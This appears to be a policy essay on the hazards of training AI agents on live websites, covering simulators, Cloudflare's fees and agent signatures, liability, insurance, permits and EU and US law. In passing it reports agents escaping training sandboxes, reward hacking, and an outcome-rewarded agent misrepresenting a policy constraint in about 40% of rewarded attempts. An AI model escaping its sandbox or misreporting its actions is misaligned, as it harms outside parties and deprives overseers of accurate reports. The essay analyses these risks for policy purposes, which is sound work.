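Zapier, whose software connects business applications, built simulated versions of such applications for a benchmark. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the simulations require the same fields as the real interfaces and return realistic errors, but keep all data local. Developers can also train agents in them. Prime Intellect says the scoring is the hardest part to build because of the risk of reward hacking.

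This approach depends on owners, who can refuse. A shop that sells its own AI assistant has little reason to help a competitor, and an owner that does cooperate could demand an exclusive deal. Test accounts also leave out other people, so a test payment never leads to an angry customer or a suspicious bank.

### Charging, identifying and blocking agents

Websites can also make live practice harder or more expensive. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began blocking unauthorised AI crawlers by default in July 2025 and launched a trial that let sites charge crawlers. By June 2026, 52% of crawler requests on its network were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025, according to InfoQ (2026). Because crawlers only collect pages, the figure shows demand for live data, not for practising tasks on live sites.

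Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's defaults have allowed search crawlers but blocked training and agent use on pages with advertisements, as Softprom's *Cloudflare Empowers the Agentic Internet* explains. An agent practising on such a page would fall into both blocked categories.

*Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, by Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, describes a system Cloudflare is also building to let sites charge for any page, dataset or software tool. Agents pay in stablecoins, digital money tied to an ordinary currency, through an open protocol called x402. Early sellers include the financial site Stocktwits, and Cloudflare has started a closed beta for other US sellers. Amazon's cloud service already offers x402 payments to all its customers. European sellers face a tax problem because the VAT they owe depends on where the buyer is, and the payments can be anonymous.

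Even a fee of one cent a page would add 13 cents to the cost of a 13.2-step rollout and lower the developer's break-even point from 286,000 to about 99,000 rollouts. A fee of about three-quarters of a cent would lower it to 118,000, which was society's break-even point when each live rollout did $0.10 of harm.

But the fee bears little relation to the harm. An agent pays as much to read a page as to submit a false order, and the money goes to the site's owner even if a seller or another customer suffers the loss. Fees are also harder on small developers. A run of 24,000 rollouts would cost about $3,200 at one cent a page, which is a lot for a university group but trivial for a large laboratory. The Internet Governance Project (2025) criticises Cloudflare's marketplace as a new phase of "data enclosure".

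Google has a different advantage. Its crawler collects pages for both search and AI training, so a site that blocks it may disappear from search results. The Next Web (2026) reports that this gives Google about twice as much access to data as rival AI firms have.

Identification may be more useful than charging, because it helps victims find out who harmed them. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes Web Bot Auth, in which an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests so that the site can check who sent them. The site could then limit the agent's speed, send it to a test copy of the site or complain to its developer. But signing is voluntary, and developers will have a reason to stop if sites block every agent that identifies itself.

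### Strict liability, insurance and permits

Liability raises φ, the share of the harm that a developer expects to pay for, which makes removing a sandbox less profitable. Strict liability would help because victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to find the developer and sue. If only a third of victims recovered anything, tripling their damages would make the developer expect to pay for all the harm.

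The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI, arguing that both are abnormally dangerous. Weil would also let courts add punitive damages when a small accident shows that the developer risked a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. If an agent escaped during training and did little damage but could easily have disabled a hospital, its developer could face a heavy penalty. This would be difficult to apply because courts would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen.

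Europe's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, makes companies strictly liable for defective software. It does little about training because it doesn't cover an agent until someone sells it or puts it into service. Only individuals can claim compensation, so the directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face recover the cost of the break-in.

Compulsory insurance deals with developers that can't afford to pay. In the earlier example, the start-up with $1 million had no financial reason to isolate its network. Suppose it must insure the full $10 million risk, and the insurer charges the expected loss plus 30%. The premium is $1.3 million with basic network rules and $260,000 with an isolated network. Isolation costs $200,000, so the start-up now saves $840,000 by isolating its network.

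This works only if the insurer can check the network. If it charges every developer the same premium, isolation doesn't save the start-up any money. Insurers also have few past accidents to base prices on, and some would rather avoid the risk. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording that excludes generative AI from general business policies.

Permits, which already govern self-driving cars, let a regulator act before anyone is hurt. A similar permit for software could apply only to agents that can change outside systems during training. A developer might start with read-only access, then move to reversible actions and later to small payments, while reporting every escape within ten days. Agents would sign their requests so that they could be identified.

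A permit system would be harder to enforce for agent training than for driverless cars, because police can see a car blocking a fire engine but hardly anyone outside the company can see a training run. Enforcement would therefore depend on inspections, preserved logs and staff who report problems. The system would also need an exemption for low-risk research, or a student testing a small shopping agent might need a permit.

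### Do AI laws cover training?

The EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but it doesn't exempt testing "in real world conditions." The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, however, so a long training run on live websites may not count as such testing.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models a broader duty to assess and reduce systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The accompanying voluntary code of practice covers a model's whole life and includes loss of control among the risks. These rules clearly apply to training, but they only concern very large risks, and a developer can avoid them by never offering the model in Europe.

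California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their most advanced models. An agent practising inside a laboratory plausibly counts as internal use, though the law doesn't define the term. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the $10 million escape in the earlier example would be far below the threshold.

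In California, developers must also report certain incidents within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer therefore might not have to report an agent that damages another company's servers without deceiving the developer.

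New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows California's law but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned deploying unreasonably dangerous models, except for training and evaluation.

Companies' frameworks also focus on release. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and "sufficient safeguards during development" only for those it rates "Critical". In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Companies can also change their frameworks at any time.

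None of these laws requires a developer to isolate an agent's network during training. A direct rule could require this, for instance by allowing connections only to an approved list of sites. It would reduce the chance of an accident even if the developer expected to pay nothing for the harm. But a sandbox can fail, as the ROME incident showed, so a useful rule would also make developers test the sandbox and report escapes, including harmless ones.

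### Practising only part of a live task

Developers can also reduce the risk by limiting what an agent does on live systems.

| Design | What the agent can practise | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded site | Finding its way around real pages | Actions nobody recorded, and most changes to stored data |
| Read-only access | Searching and reading current pages | Orders, messages and their consequences |
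| Human approval | Complete tasks | Speed, and the results of refused actions |
| Data from an older model | Learning from complete tasks at second hand | The results of actions only the new model would take |

When Kar and colleagues tested agents on live websites, one trained only on recorded sites succeeded on 35.3% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 39.2% for one trained only on generated sites and 28.6% for the original model. On a shopping test, the agent trained on recordings scored 35.8% and the one trained on generated sites scored 34.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Recordings therefore provide much of the benefit without any live practice. Mixing recorded and generated sites brought no further improvement in the team's early trials.

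Limiting an agent to read-only access takes little away from its training when its job is to find information. For purchases, a developer could let the agent fill in the order and stop before the final click. The agent would practise nearly every step but never learn that the shop rejects its address format or sends a security code.

Human approval keeps that last step but is expensive. If each check takes a minute and the reviewer earns $30 an hour, approval adds 50 cents to every rollout. Checking a run of 54,000 rollouts would take 900 hours and cost $27,000, more than a replica site. Approval therefore makes more sense for a few hundred final rollouts than for early training.

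Reviewers also need to see the action itself, not just the agent's account of it. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated Uber customer-service desk with separate tools for looking up information and for taking actions such as refunds. When the agent was rewarded only for the outcome, it misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of its rewarded attempts. A reviewer who relied on the agent's explanation could easily approve a refund that company policy forbids.

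In the last design, an older, tested model does the live work and the new one learns from the recordings. This can work well. The Qwen team's search agent improved about as much from predicting recorded responses as from live practice. The recordings become less useful as the two models' choices diverge. If they would choose the same action 90% of the time, only about a quarter of 13-step recordings and about 1.5% of 40-step recordings would match the new model's choices throughout. The new model can still learn from the rest, but they can't show what its own choices would have led to.

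### Changes that could backfire

Charging for access could increase live training. A laboratory can't train agents on a site that blocks them all, but if the site starts charging a cent a page, a well-funded laboratory can train them there as much as it likes. Site owners could avoid this by selling access to a test copy instead.

Shared tools can make live training easier too. Hugging Face promotes OpenEnv environments as behaving the same way in simulation and in production. That makes practice more realistic, but it may also let a developer connect a half-trained agent to a real service with very few changes. Agents at many companies could also learn the same bad habit because of a flaw in a popular shared environment.

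Liability can discourage developers from looking for problems. California's lawsuit cites more than 80 incidents that OpenAI acknowledged, and other developers may conclude that it's safer not to count theirs. US pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to NASA's confidential system can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. As a partial remedy, AI developers could receive similar protection for reporting near misses, while still paying for any damage.

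Strict rules in one country could also lead developers to move live training elsewhere. In the earlier example, liability alone probably wouldn't cause this, because it would add only $20,000 to a project with 200,000 rollouts. Waiting for a permit could cost much more. A two-month wait would cost about $31 million if it wasted 1% of the $52 million a day projected for OpenAI's research computing.

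Moving the servers abroad wouldn't protect the victims, because an agent can reach the same websites from almost anywhere. Rules that apply to every company selling in a market, wherever it trains its models, are harder to escape than rules that depend on where its servers are. But a developer that sells only in countries with weak rules would avoid both kinds, and might take customers from more careful rivals.

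A large laboratory could also stay where it is and buy its live recordings from a small contractor with few assets. The contractor would run the unsandboxed agents, and anyone they harmed could collect little from it. Lawmakers could protect victims by requiring the contractor to carry insurance or by making the laboratory share the contractor's liability.
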